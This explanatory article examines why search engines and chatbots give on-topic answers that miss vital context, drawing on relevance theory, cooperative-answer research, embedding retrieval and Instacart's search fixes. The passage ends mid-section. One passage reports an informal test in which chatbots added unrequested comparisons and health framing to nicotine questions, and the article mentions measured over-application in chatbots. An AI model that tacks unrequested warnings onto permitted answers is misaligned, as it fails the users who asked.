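# Why chatbots and search engines give relevant answers that miss vital context, and what human correction contributes

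## What a relevant answer can leave out

Search engines and chatbots usually stay on the subject, but their answers can still fail the person who asked by omitting or ignoring a fact that would have changed what that person did next. Librarians, philosophers of language and the builders of early question-answering programs all ran into this problem before the web existed, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

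Suppose someone types only the word "cigarettes" into an online shop's search box, and the top results are nicotine patches. If she wants to buy a packet, the patches don't help, and a useful answer would give a price or tell her that the shop sells no tobacco. A man who wants to quit after smoking for twenty years might type the same word, and the patches may be just what he needs. A third person might be writing an article about tobacco taxes and have no use for either product.

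The query is what the three users typed, and the intent is what each of them wants to achieve with it. Context means the facts outside the query's words that change which answer is useful, such as the user's purpose, circumstances or location. Because all three sent the same query, an engine with nothing else to go on will show them the same list. A list about patches is roughly on topic for all three, since patches have to do with smoking, but it is useful to only one of them.

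### How search engines and chatbots produce answers

Before anyone searches, a search engine collects pages or product descriptions and builds an index, which lists the documents that contain each word. When someone enters a query, the engine selects candidate documents from the index and scores each one. Older scoring methods give higher scores to documents that use the query's words often, and they give extra weight to words that are rare in the collection, since a match on "nicotine" is better evidence of relevance than a match on "the". Many engines also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar lists for related texts. Web engines also use the number of sites that link to a page, what earlier users clicked on, and roughly where the searcher is. A formula combines all this into one score per document, and the engine sorts the documents by score.

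A search engine that ranks products by relevance puts the best match first, even if that match is poor. If a shop stocks no cigarettes, a search for them may well put nicotine patches at the top because their description mentions cigarettes three times. Their position in the list doesn't show the shopper that they are a poor match.

A large language model, the program inside a modern chatbot, does one thing over and over. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers first set the model's internal numbers by having it predict the next token across a vast body of text, and then train it further on human feedback so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. To write a reply, the chatbot's software picks a token from among the probable ones, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If x stands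 for the text the model starts from, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on x, which contains all the information the model has about this particular user. Besides the latest message, x may include the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and saved notes. If none of these mentions that the user is trying to give up smoking, the reply will reflect what usually suits people who send such a message.

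Many chatbots now combine a search engine with a language model. The software turns the user's message into one or more search queries, copies passages from the best-ranked results into x, and has the model write an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It gives the model newer and more specific text than its training did, but it also adds places where context can be lost. The search query may omit a detail the user mentioned. The ranking may place a general page above one that states an exception, or the copied passage may end a sentence before the exception. The model may also omit the exception when it condenses five pages into a paragraph.

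### Topical relevance and usefulness

Search engineers have always said that they want relevant results, but the word has two senses. *Relevance* (Saracevic, 2007), a survey of the field, opens with a dictionary definition of each. In one, something is relevant if it bears on the matter at hand, and in the other, relevance is the ability of a retrieval system to find material that satisfies the user's needs. An earlier review, *Relevance reconsidered* (Saracevic, 1996), sorted the theories into systems, communication, situational and psychological frameworks, and suggested that more than one kind of relevance is involved when people search. Two kinds matter most here. An answer has topical relevance if it is about the subject of the query. It is useful if it helps this user with this purpose, which information scientists also call situational relevance or utility.

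In *A definition of relevance for information retrieval* (1971), William S. Cooper proposed a logical definition of relevance for a system that stores sentences and answers yes-or-no questions. A set of stored sentences that entails an answer is minimal if removing any sentence breaks the entailment. A sentence is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set that entails "yes" or "no". For example, the question might be whether the corner shop sells cigarettes, and the system might hold three sentences: "The corner shop is a newsagent", "Every newsagent in town sells cigarettes", and "Nicotine patches ease the craving for cigarettes". The first two together entail "yes", so both are relevant. The third belongs to no minimal set, even though it mentions cigarettes. Without the minimality requirement it would count as relevant, because a valid proof stays valid when an unnecessary premise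 is added.

This is a stricter notion than topical relevance, and it would exclude the patches. But Cooper claimed mathematical precision only for questions in a formal language, and he offered the definition as a conceptual aid for ordinary prose. The definition also requires a question, and "cigarettes" is not one. Even when there is a question, the definition doesn't establish whether a sentence is useful, because the user may have known for years a sentence that the proof needs.

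Patrick Wilson, of Berkeley's library school, built on Cooper's idea in a 1973 paper on situational relevance. As White explains in the encyclopedia article *Patrick Wilson*, Wilson replaced strict entailment with evidence that raises or lowers a probability, and he tied relevance to one person's concerns. A concern is a matter that could turn out in several ways, some of which the person prefers to others. In an example White adapts, someone believes that her bank balance is at least $150 and strongly prefers that it be. The statement that it is at least $150 today is directly relevant because it answers her question. The news that her cheque for $175 has just bounced does not answer the question as she put it, but it is indirectly relevant because it makes her belief far less probable. It stays relevant even if she ignores the bank's alerts, because Wilson treated relevance as a matter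 of logic, independent of how the information strikes anyone.

Wilson also defined need in a way that gives a test for vital context. He wrote that a person needs information if lacking it leads to a worse decision. If the decision would have been no worse without it, the person may have wanted the information but did not need it. A user can therefore be content with an answer that lacks something vital, and Wilson warned designers about this because a feeling of satisfaction may be illusory.

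Systems work from topics largely because topics take little effort to identify. White notes that library cataloguers, who have no time to read the books, copy or rephrase key words from titles. To index by use, they would have to guess what each book might one day be good for, and Wilson admitted that people are bad at such guesses. White thinks Wilson overlooked citation indexes, which don't require guessing because they record the uses later authors found for a work. White repeats a count by Eugene Garfield, who proposed such an index in 1955. Of 23 papers that had cited Hans Selye's classic article on the general adaptation syndrome, the standard medical index listed none under "Adaptation", so a search under that subject would have missed them all.

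Wilson's own remedy was to ask a knowledgeable person, who can fit advice to the particular case. A document deals with a general type of circumstance, and the reader cannot learn from it whether their own circumstances fit that type. Wilson added that documents do not rewrite themselves on demand to fit new questions. A chatbot more or less does this, which resolves his second complaint but not his first, because rewriting a page for the user helps only if the model has the facts about the user.

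### What a listener takes from a reply

People rarely spell out their purposes to each other either, and the philosopher Paul Grice explained how they still manage to communicate. According to his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* sets out the several groups of maxims that fall under this principle. The maxims of quantity are to be as informative as required and no more so. The only maxim of relation is "Be relevant". Speakers should also be truthful (quality) and clear (manner).

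The maxims matter mostly because listeners use them to infer things that speakers leave unsaid. A driver remarks that he is low on petrol, and a passer-by mentions a station around the corner. She has not said that the station is open, but he will assume she has no reason to think it is closed, since otherwise her remark would be pointless. The same kind of inference lets people treat questions as requests. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who hears "Could you close the door?" gets up and closes it.

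The maxims can also conflict. A speaker who wants to be informative enough may have too little evidence for a fuller statement. A fuller answer to the cigarette search would start from a guess about what the searcher wants, and a one-word query provides little evidence for any guess.

Listeners bring these habits to machines. Kaplan (1978), in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, argued that a program which accepts questions in ordinary English leads its users to expect the ordinary conventions of conversation. Kaplan was working on programs that looked up answers in databases, and he complained that most of them stonewalled by giving narrow, correct replies that ignored what the questioner was after. In his invented example, a user asks which students got an F in a university course, CIS500, in spring 1977, and the program returns an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed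 and how many passed, and the program answers "no" and "zero." All of these replies are true, but the user learns that the course did not run that term only after thinking to ask.

Kaplan's explanation starts from what users assume when they ask a question. Suppose a customer asks a clerk which of the departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners. Every direct answer except "None" entails that some department sells knives. If she knew that no department did, she would already know the answer and have no reason to ask, so her question shows that she believes some department sells knives. Kaplan called a proposition entailed by all but one of a question's direct answers a presumption of the question. (A presupposition is entailed by every direct answer. Asking on what day John has his weekly piano lesson, for example, presupposes that he has one.) If the presumption is false, "None"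 is correct but also confirms the customer's mistake. A cooperative clerk would tell her that no department sells knives.

His program, CO-OP, could do what the clerk does without any knowledge of shops or universities. It turned a question into a graph whose points are sets and whose lines are the relations between them. "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" yields four sets: students, Fs, linguistics and courses. Each connected part of the graph is a smaller query, and the user presumes that each one has results. So when the whole query returned nothing, CO-OP ran the smaller ones, and if it found no linguistics courses, it replied that it did not know of any. Applied to the shop, the method would add a line above the patches saying that the shop sells no cigarettes, which is what the would-be buyer most needs to know. It would not help the journalist, because CO-OP used only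 the phrasing of the question and the contents of the database, and her reason for searching is in neither.

Kaplan's users had made a mistake that the program could detect. *Preventing False Inferences* (Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, 1984) covers replies that can mislead even when nothing in the question points to a mistake. Grice's maxim of quality tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false. The paper uses a revised version, in which speakers whose words may imply something they believe to be false must add enough information to block the implication.

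Their simplest case is Sam, an associate professor without tenure. Most associate professors have tenure, so someone who asks whether Sam is an associate professor and hears only "Yes" will assume he has it too. The reply should be "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure." Another case comes from a mail program of the time. A user who had read all his messages could leave the program by pressing the return key; otherwise, he had to type QUIT. Suppose a new user who has just finished reading his messages asks how to get out. "Press return" is true and is the easiest way, but he will be stuck the next time he wants to leave with messages unread. The answer should also tell him that return works now because he has read everything, and that QUIT always works.

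The example closest to today's chatbots is a student who asks, late in the term, whether she can drop a course. The direct answer is no, because it is too late. But people who consult an expert expect a response to their goal as well as their words, and the student's goal is presumably to avoid a bad grade. If the expert only says no, the student will conclude that nothing can be done. Joshi and his colleagues had the expert add that she can take an incomplete and ask for more time to finish the work. They went through the possible situations, each of which calls for a different reply to the same question: dropping the course is the only way to reach the goal, there is a better way, dropping it won't work but something else will, or nothing will help.

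Any sentence can mislead somebody about something, so *Preventing False Inferences* requires the respondent to block only the false conclusions it can check against the knowledge already in focus for answering the question. This keeps the work manageable, but it also means that the reply omits any vital fact outside that focus, even if the fact is elsewhere in the system's database. The paper also leaves one sort of case for later. For example, someone asks whether he can buy a $50,000 savings bond. He can, but the bond isn't the best way to meet his goal, because other investments would give him the same security and a higher return.

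Later work in the same line treated such additions as normal parts of a reply. *The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent*, a project description from the University of Pennsylvania, drew on transcripts of natural dialogue. In such dialogue, cooperative respondents typically answer the question, point out a misconception, and describe and justify another course of action all at once. Unlike language models, these programs reasoned over an explicit list of facts and goals, which made it possible to identify exactly which fact a reply had left out.

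### Four kinds of missing context

What goes missing is of four main kinds, and they differ in where the missing fact is to be found.

The three cigarette searchers have different purposes, and so do a student who wants to drop a course and one who only wants to know the rules. Only the user knows the purpose, but a system can guess it from earlier messages or from what most people want, or it can ask.

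Personal circumstances can make an answer unsuitable even when the system guesses the searcher's purpose correctly. If he does want to quit smoking but adhesives give him a rash, nicotine patches are a relevant suggestion that won't suit him. Location, age, income and health can matter in the same way. These facts may be in a user profile or an earlier conversation, but often the searcher has never typed them anywhere.

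An unstated condition is a fact that an answer must respect even though nobody mentions it. The petrol station must be open to be of any use to the driver. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash needs the car to be there when he arrives. These conditions are distinctive because any competent adult could supply them from general knowledge, so the user cannot fairly be blamed for leaving them out. The opposite fault, over-application, is acting on a condition or concern that does not hold in the case at hand. A shop that assumed everyone who searches for cigarettes is trying to quit would make this mistake with two of the three searchers.

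An answer can also drop a qualification that its source contained. For example, the shop might take back patches within thirty days only if the box is unopened, but its chatbot tells a customer that patches can be returned within thirty days. The customer opens the box, tries a patch, and then learns that the rest can't be returned. The missing condition was on the page the chatbot drew its answer from, so neither the customer's silence nor a gap in common sense can explain the omission.

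These kinds of omission overlap. A leaflet's warning to people with sensitive skin is a qualification in a source, but it also matters only to some readers, so a summary without it harms only a few of them. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because they need different remedies. A better summary can restore a dropped qualification, but finding out that the reader has a rash takes more than summarizing the source.

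### Errors, inventions and ambiguous questions

Three other faults are easy to confuse with missing context. A factual error is the easiest to distinguish, at least in principle. Checking each sentence of an answer against the facts will catch an error, but the replies about CIS500 would all pass that check. The mail program example is harder to classify. "You can get out by pressing return" is true for this user at this moment, but a beginner will read it as a general instruction for using the program, and in that sense it is false. Whether it is an error or an omission depends on how much the speaker meant it to cover, which a short chatbot answer seldom makes clear.

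Invention, which people who work on language models usually call hallucination, means that an answer contains something with no basis in any source or in the world, such as a court case that never took place or a product that no one sells. An answer that misses context may invent nothing, but an uncorrected assumption can lead to invention. Suppose that John, in the earlier question about the day of his weekly piano lesson, takes no lessons. Kaplan's databases would have returned nothing. A language model produces a likely continuation, which for that question is a day of the week. If the chatbot answers "Tuesday", it has invented the day because it did not correct the false presupposition that John takes lessons. No other day would be right either, so the useful correction from a fact-checker is that there are no lessons.

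A query is ambiguous when its wording has more than one meaning. Underspecification is a closely related problem, in which the available context does not settle which answer is right. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* and define underspecification formally. They describe a problem by its variables, the constraints that link them, the values already known and a target to be found. The problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values leave more than one possible value for the target, and its degree is the smallest number of further facts guaranteed to determine that value. Suppose the target is an animal that can swim, and shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle are all still possible. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always identify it, so the degree is three, although the first fact is enough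 if the animal is the shark. The puzzle is underspecified because these facts are missing, even though every word in it is clear.

Real questions can be hard to classify as either ambiguous or incomplete. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, give the example "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" The question can be called ambiguous, because a football team and a baseball team share the name, or incomplete, because it doesn't say which sport the user follows. They take the broader view and count it as underspecified, along with "what's the capital?", which lacks a country, and a request for the best smartwatches, which lacks a standard for "best". The distinction matters little here, because knowing the sport resolves the question either way.

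On that broad definition, the problem is common even in tests of how well models answer questions. The same three authors had a language model sort 3,824 questions from four well-known collections, and it marked between 16 and 53 per cent of the questions in each collection as underspecified. These figures are rough, because the model agreed with expert labels on only 77 per cent of a small check set. The two models they tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse on the underspecified questions in every collection. When another model rewrote those questions to be fully specified, GPT-4o's score on one collection of real search queries rose from 37 to 57 per cent. The rewriting model had seen the correct answers, so that gain is an upper limit on what clearer questions could bring. On a collection of quiz questions, Gemini's score fell slightly after the rewriting.

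Even a clear question can get an answer that isn't useful. "Can I drop this course?" has only one meaning and, late in the term, only one correct answer, but a student can get that answer without ever learning that she could have taken an incomplete.

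## How similarity search can answer "cigarettes" with nicotine patches

Word matching alone could explain the nicotine patches, because their descriptions mention cigarettes. The American retailer Target's product page for *NicoDerm CQ Stop Smoking Aid Clear Patches Step 1* recommends one patch a day "if you smoke more than 10 cigarettes a day". Deleting that sentence would remove the word match, but it would matter much less to a search engine that compares embeddings, which can match a query to a product even when they share no words.

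### How texts become lists of numbers

Developers usually build an embedding model from an existing language model. They have it output one list of numbers per text, often a few hundred to about 4,000 numbers long, and train it on pairs of texts that belong together. A pair might be a question and a passage that answers it, or a query and the product a shopper bought after typing it.

In each training step, the model computes a list for a query, for its partner, and for a batch of other documents. The training program scores every document against the query and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the partner's score rises relative to the rest. A common measure of the remaining error is

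loss = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity score, q is the query and d⁺ is its partner. The sum runs over every document in the batch, including the partner, and τ is a small number that magnifies differences between scores. The loss is close to zero when the partner scores well above every other document in the batch. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) compares this loss, called InfoNCE, with two alternatives and finds that it works best.

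The formula doesn't account for purpose, so the model learns to place texts close together if they resemble texts that somebody paired, whatever the reason for the pairing. What it learns also depends on the other documents in the batch. It learns little from pushing away an easy wrong answer to "cigarettes", such as a garden hose. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) credits much of the progress in this kind of search to hard negatives, which are wrong answers that closely resemble right ones. A nicotine patch could serve as a hard negative for "cigarettes", but only if someone had decided it was wrong.

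To compare two lists, the engine usually computes their cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The dot product q · d multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in q. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Nearly all current models scale every list to length 1, so the dot product alone gives the cosine.

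The engine computes and stores the lists for its products in advance. When a query arrives, the engine computes a list for it, finds the k stored lists most similar to that list, and returns those k products in order of similarity. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, call the stored collection a frozen index because the engine reuses it unchanged for every query. The nicotine patch therefore has the same list whether the searcher wants to quit smoking or buy a packet of cigarettes. Developers can set a minimum similarity score to keep poor matches out of the results.

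### The patch and the lighter

A small invented example makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that each list has only three numbers, for nicotine, smoking and quitting. (Real embeddings have no such labels, and a property like "helps people quit" may be spread over hundreds of positions.)

| Text | Nicotine | Smoking | Quitting | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "cigarettes" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | |
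| Packet of cigarettes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Nicotine patch | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Lighter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

Every list has length 1, so the similarity is the dot product. For the patch it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.64, and for the lighter it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0.60. If the shop has no cigarettes, the patch comes first.

Although a patch is for quitting and a cigarette is for continuing to smoke, this opposition subtracts nothing from the patch's dot product, because the query is zero on the quitting axis. The patch's quitting value does lower its score slightly, but indirectly. The list's length is fixed at 1, so a nonzero quitting value means a smaller nicotine value. A product at (1, 0, 0), all nicotine, would score 0.80.

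The product lists could serve other searchers well. A query at (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which points away from quitting, gives the lighter a score of 0.67 and the patch 0.33. A query at (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), for the man who wants to quit, gives the patch 0.93 and the lighter 0.33. But an encoder that receives only the word "cigarettes" computes (0.8, 0.6, 0) for every searcher.

Training can shift the ranking, and the direction depends on the training pairs. Suppose a batch contains only the patch and the lighter, and τ is 0.07, the starting value in *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on product search. The fraction inside the loss is then about 0.64 for the patch and 0.36 for the lighter. If the shopper bought the lighter, the loss is 1.02, and training pulls the lighter towards the query. If she bought the patch, the loss is only 0.45, but training still pulls the patch closer. A shop that sells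 no cigarettes and trains on its own sales may therefore train its engine to associate "cigarettes" with patches.

A minimum score of 0.7 would remove both products here, and the shop could instead show a message that it sells no cigarettes. Choosing such a cut-off is harder with real embeddings. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that embeddings from BERT, an older family of language models, crowd into a narrow cone, so unrelated sentences can score between 0.4 and 0.7. A score of 0.64 might then mean nothing. Contrastive training of the kind described above reduces the crowding. The paper adds that search usually works despite high baseline scores because only the order of the top results matters, but the order is little help to a shopper when every result is poor.

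### Related things and things with the same purpose

Researchers knew long before modern chatbots that related words are not always similar in meaning. SimLex-999, a test that Hill, Reichart and Korhonen published in 2015, contains 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity rather than relatedness. "Coast" and "shore" score high, while "clothes" and "closet" score low even though they often appear together. A model that learns from which words appear together tends to overrate the similarity of pairs like "clothes" and "closet".

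Cigarettes and nicotine patches are a harder case than clothes and closets, because whether they share a purpose depends on the user. On a long flight, a smoker might want a patch for the same reason as a cigarette, to ease a craving. Human graders of product searches have labels for exact matches, substitutes and complements, but even they would have to guess which label fits the patch.

*CoDeR* (2026), which proposes scoring topic and constraints separately, describes the same problem in whole sentences. It notes that embedding search matches topics well but can fail when the user's intent depends on negation, exclusion or opposites. A product that satisfies a condition and one that violates it can be equally close to the query. So adding "not patches" to a search for cigarettes may move the query closer to patches.

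Developers can try to correct this fault by training the model with near misses as wrong answers, but this can make general search results worse. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) tested the method with sentences that differed from the right ones in small but decisive ways, such as a swapped role or a moved "not". On a set of general search tests, a standard score for the quality of the top ten results fell by about 9 per cent, and the share of searches with a correct first result fell by 12 to 13 per cent. The experiment used two small models, so the drop may be smaller in larger ones. According to the paper, a single similarity score has to express both the general topic and the fine distinction, so improving one can worsen the other.

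A shop can also avoid the problem by deciding for itself which products count as similar. *The other kind of semantic search* (Doug, 2025), a daily tip from a search consultant, describes mapping queries and products into a hierarchy of categories. A search for a leather couch leads to couches and sofas, then to recliners in the neighbouring category, and perhaps to living-room tables, unless the shop excludes them. If patches are under health and cigarettes under tobacco, the shop can exclude everything outside tobacco from a search for cigarettes, but it has to make such decisions for thousands of categories.

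### What a single list of numbers can represent

Weller and colleagues ask whether the format itself sets a limit. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there should be some query whose list scores all k above all the rest by a margin of at least 2γ. Two different sets then need query lists that lie a certain distance apart, and only so many points can keep that distance on a sphere with d dimensions. Counting them gives a lower limit on the number of dimensions:

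d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. With γ = 0.1, a million documents and sets of 100, the limit is 425 dimensions. It is very loose for small collections. For pairs drawn from 100 documents it requires only 4, but when the researchers let a program place the lists freely, without having to represent any text, the program needed more than 18.

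Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes apples?", each with two right answers. Leading embedding models ranked fewer than 20 per cent of the right documents in their top 100, while BM25, a standard keyword method from the 1990s, found nearly all of them. *Latent Terms* (2026) reproduced the pattern. Keyword search handles synonyms poorly, however. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms in a version with 46 documents, BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent, while the score of Qwen3, one of the embedding models, fell by 39 per cent.

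Two papers from 2026 dispute how far the number of dimensions explains these failures. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* argues that the number of dimensions needed by the best attainable embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* points out that the theory behind LIMIT does not show that LIMIT itself needs many dimensions. Weller and colleagues had found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-document version, yet every embedding model they tried failed on it.

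Wikum and colleagues measured how well the stored document lists could perform with an ideal query list. For each query in 20 datasets, they used the known right answers to compute a query list that ranked those answers as high as possible. These ideal lists recovered more than 95 per cent of the right documents in almost every case. Trained query encoders rarely reached 50 per cent and often stayed under 25. On BRIGHT, a set of demanding questions, one fine-tuned encoder recovered 98 per cent of the right documents for its training queries and 25 per cent for new ones. The comparison favours the stored lists, since no search engine has the answers in advance, but it shows that most of the loss occurs when the query is turned into numbers.

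*The Voronoi Bottleneck* puts more weight on the number of dimensions. Its manual analysis of 500 failed retrievals attributed 40 per cent of them to too few dimensions. The paper's own training method is meant to fix this kind of failure, so the figure deserves an independent check.

The dispute matters less for the cigarette search than it seems, because the single word "cigarettes" doesn't convey the searcher's purpose. More dimensions or a better encoder would help if the query contained the purpose in a form the engine mishandled. In the worked example, three dimensions were enough to rank the products sensibly for both the buyer and the man who wants to quit, provided that each sent a different query list.

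The same is true of two methods that need more computation. Multi-vector models store a separate list for each word or piece of a word, and compare the query's parts with the document's parts. Re-rankers process the query and a candidate document together. On LIMIT, Wikum and colleagues' fine-tuned multi-vector model found 99.8 per cent of the right documents for new queries, compared with 7 per cent for the single-list model. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, all 46 documents and 1,000 queries from the small version at once, and it answered every query correctly. Such a model could easily identify a patch as a quitting aid from its description, but it would still have to guess whether the searcher wants one.

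### Similarity, an empty shelf or a health policy

The cigarette search is an illustration not based on any known case, so there are no server logs to check for why the patches came first. They may have ranked first because of their similarity to the query. The shop may also stock no cigarettes and offer the nearest thing it has, or someone there may have decided to steer smokers towards quitting.

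The first two explanations are compatible. Similarity explains why the patch ranks above the lighter, and the lack of cigarettes in the shop explains why either of them is at the top, since a packet of cigarettes would have scored 1.00. A good test is therefore to run the same engine in a shop that stocks cigarettes, as some grocers do. Lowes Foods, for example, lists *Winston Red Box Carton Cigarettes* under tobacco. If patches still ranked above cigarettes in such a shop, missing stock could not be the reason. Steering would then be a serious possibility, although a paid placement or badly chosen training pairs might have the same effect.

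Other tests separate similarity from steering more directly. An engineer could look at the patch's raw score before any later adjustments. If it is already the highest, no policy is needed to explain the patch's position. If the patch jumps from fortieth place to first after the adjustments, something other than similarity raised it. Changing the query also helps. A hand-written rule typically applies to a list of words, so it might miss "smokes" or "twenty Marlboro", while an embedding model would probably still place both near nicotine products. The best evidence would be the shop's own records, such as a rule that pins patches to the top or a memo explaining why.

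Target is a partial parallel. The chain sells no tobacco in its shops or online but does sell nicotine gum and lozenges, according to *Does Target Sell Cigarettes?* on the consumer site QuerySprout. In April 2026, a search for "tobacco" at Target returned 256 results. Nicotine lozenges, gum and patches took up more than half of the third page. The rest included pork chops in "smoky chili butter", barbecue sauce, a tobacco-scented shower gel and a novel called *The Tobacco Wives*. This looks like a mixture of word matching and similarity, since the novel shares a word with the query and the pork chops share, at most, a smoky theme.

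Target's results for other tobacco-related searches don't look like the product of a policy to steer people towards health. In May, the top results on the first page for "tobacco" seem to have been scented candles, judging by labels such as "two-wick design". In June, a late page of results for the misspelling "ciggaret" listed beer, fragrances, records by a band called Devils Cigarette and a canvas print of a skull with a burning cigarette. A search for "blu cigs", an e-cigarette brand, returned what appear to be soft drinks. These few pages from different dates are thin evidence, and they don't rule out a special rule for the correctly spelt word "cigarettes". But they do show that Target, which had no tobacco to list, returned quitting aids amid results that nobody would choose for smokers' health.

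Some other shop could still plausibly steer smokers towards patches on purpose, and there is a reasonable defence for doing so. A determined smoker can scroll past a patch in a second or two, while someone who has been putting off quitting might see it and try. A shop that has stopped selling cigarettes for health reasons could see offering patches as part of the same decision.

However, many people who search for tobacco want to buy it. UC San Diego's *Online shopping for tobacco products rises with California flavor restrictions* reports that shopping searches for vape products were 162 per cent higher than expected after the state restricted flavoured tobacco. Treating every such search as a wish to quit is over-application, a fault that researchers have also measured in chatbots. The shop also has a commercial interest in showing patches, because it earns money from them. Showing them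 without explanation leaves the buyer unaware that the shop has no cigarettes. If the shop said it had none, then listed patches under a heading such as "If you want to quit", it would keep most of the health benefit without deceiving anyone.

A tilt towards health can also arise without anyone choosing it. In a small informal test from 2026, one person put ten questions about nicotine and smoking to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and was the only scorer of the 40 replies. The tester believes that switching from cigarettes to vapes, pouches or heated tobacco greatly reduces harm, and that answers should leave smokers confident of this. By that standard, 28 replies contained at least one inaccuracy and 35 framed the evidence in an at least slightly misleading way, mostly by playing down the benefit of switching. All four assistants correctly rated vaping as safer than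 smoking, but a frequent fault was adding a comparison with using no nicotine at all, which the smoker hadn't asked about.

The tester is neither a clinician nor a tobacco researcher, ran each question once per assistant, and saw two of the models change during the test. A doctor who thinks every smoker should hear about quitting altogether might have scored the same replies differently. The tester's suggestion about the cause is more useful here than the scores. Much of what models learn from or find on the web comes from organisations with strong views on tobacco, and a reply can repeat their framing, so a pro-health slant is weak evidence that anyone at the company intended it.

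### How Instacart corrected "protein"

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, has documented a comparable mismatch in its own search. *How Instacart transformed its search and discovery using an LLM-driven approach* (Tenneti and Gudla, 2025), a conference talk by two of its engineers, describes the part of the system that assigns each query to product categories. The rest of the engine uses those categories to find and rank products. There are about 10,000 categories. "Watermelon", for example, belongs under fruits and several broader headings.

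Instacart's older models learned from what shoppers did after each query, so they worked well for common queries but had little data for rare ones. The team therefore gave a large language model the queries and the list of categories and asked for the best matches. Its choices looked sensible to the staff, but the results were disappointing in a live test with customers. For "protein", the model picked foods such as chicken and tofu, while shoppers often wanted protein shakes, bars and supplements.

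Chicken is a good answer to "protein" in most settings, so a fact-checker would have accepted it. The model had no information showing that the query came from users of a grocery app, or what those users tend to buy. The engineers had the same problem when they asked a model to suggest related products. In their shop, "dishes" means cookware, but "Thanksgiving dishes" means food.

*Building The Intent Engine*, an article by Zhu, Shu and colleagues on Instacart's website, describes the correction in three steps. The system first retrieves the categories shoppers most often bought from after typing the query. A language model with information about Instacart in its instructions then re-ranks these candidates. Finally, a filter compares the query's embedding with that of each chosen category and discards any category that is not similar enough. For "protein", past purchases put bars and shakes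 among the candidates, so the model no longer has to rely on general knowledge about food.

For rare queries, Tenneti and Gudla report that precision (the share of assigned categories that were right) rose by more than 18 percentage points, and recall (the share of right categories that the system found) by more than 70. They also say that adding shoppers' behaviour to the instructions for related products improved engagement and revenue, but they give no figures. Zhu and colleagues report 50 per cent fewer complaints about poor results for rare queries, but that figure is for a separate component that identifies brands and other attributes. All these figures come from the company, which has not published the starting levels for precision and recall or a breakdown for "protein", so the size of the improvement for that query is unknown.

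Instacart also handles the empty shelf. If a shop has no swordfish, its system can suggest tilapia, and if "1% milk" finds nothing, it can search for "milk" instead. Tenneti and Gudla count a large drop in searches without results as a success. For milk it surely is. For a product the shop will never stock, an empty page with an explanation might serve the customer better, as Kaplan's clerk did by saying that no department sells knives. (The cigarette example cannot come from Instacart itself if the consumer blog The Grocery Store Guy's *Does Instacart Deliver Cigarettes, Tobacco, or Vapes?* is right that the company delivers neither tobacco nor over-the-counter nicotine products.)

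Purchases are an imperfect guide to intent even for ordinary groceries. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone who searches for bread but buys bananas. Purchase counts also favour what most customers buy, so the customer who did want chicken when she typed "protein" may now have to scroll further for it.

The three steps could make the results worse when someone searches for "cigarettes" in a shop that sells none. Nobody can buy cigarettes there, so the purchases that follow the search come only from people who settled for something else. The sales data don't record the shoppers who left to buy cigarettes elsewhere. If a few of those who stayed bought nicotine patches, quitting aids become a leading candidate category. The re-ranking model is unlikely to demote that category, and the final filter keeps it because it is closely related to the query.

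## Unstated conditions that chatbots overlook or wrongly apply

A search for only the word "cigarettes" doesn't indicate the user's purpose, but chatbots can overlook an unstated condition even when the user states the purpose. In February 2026, someone posting as Kévin on the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) recounts that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

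Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The answer "walk" fits the distance, which is the only number in the question and the usual basis for choosing between the two. It would be good advice to someone going out for coffee. The question also states the purpose of the trip, and leaves out only that the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

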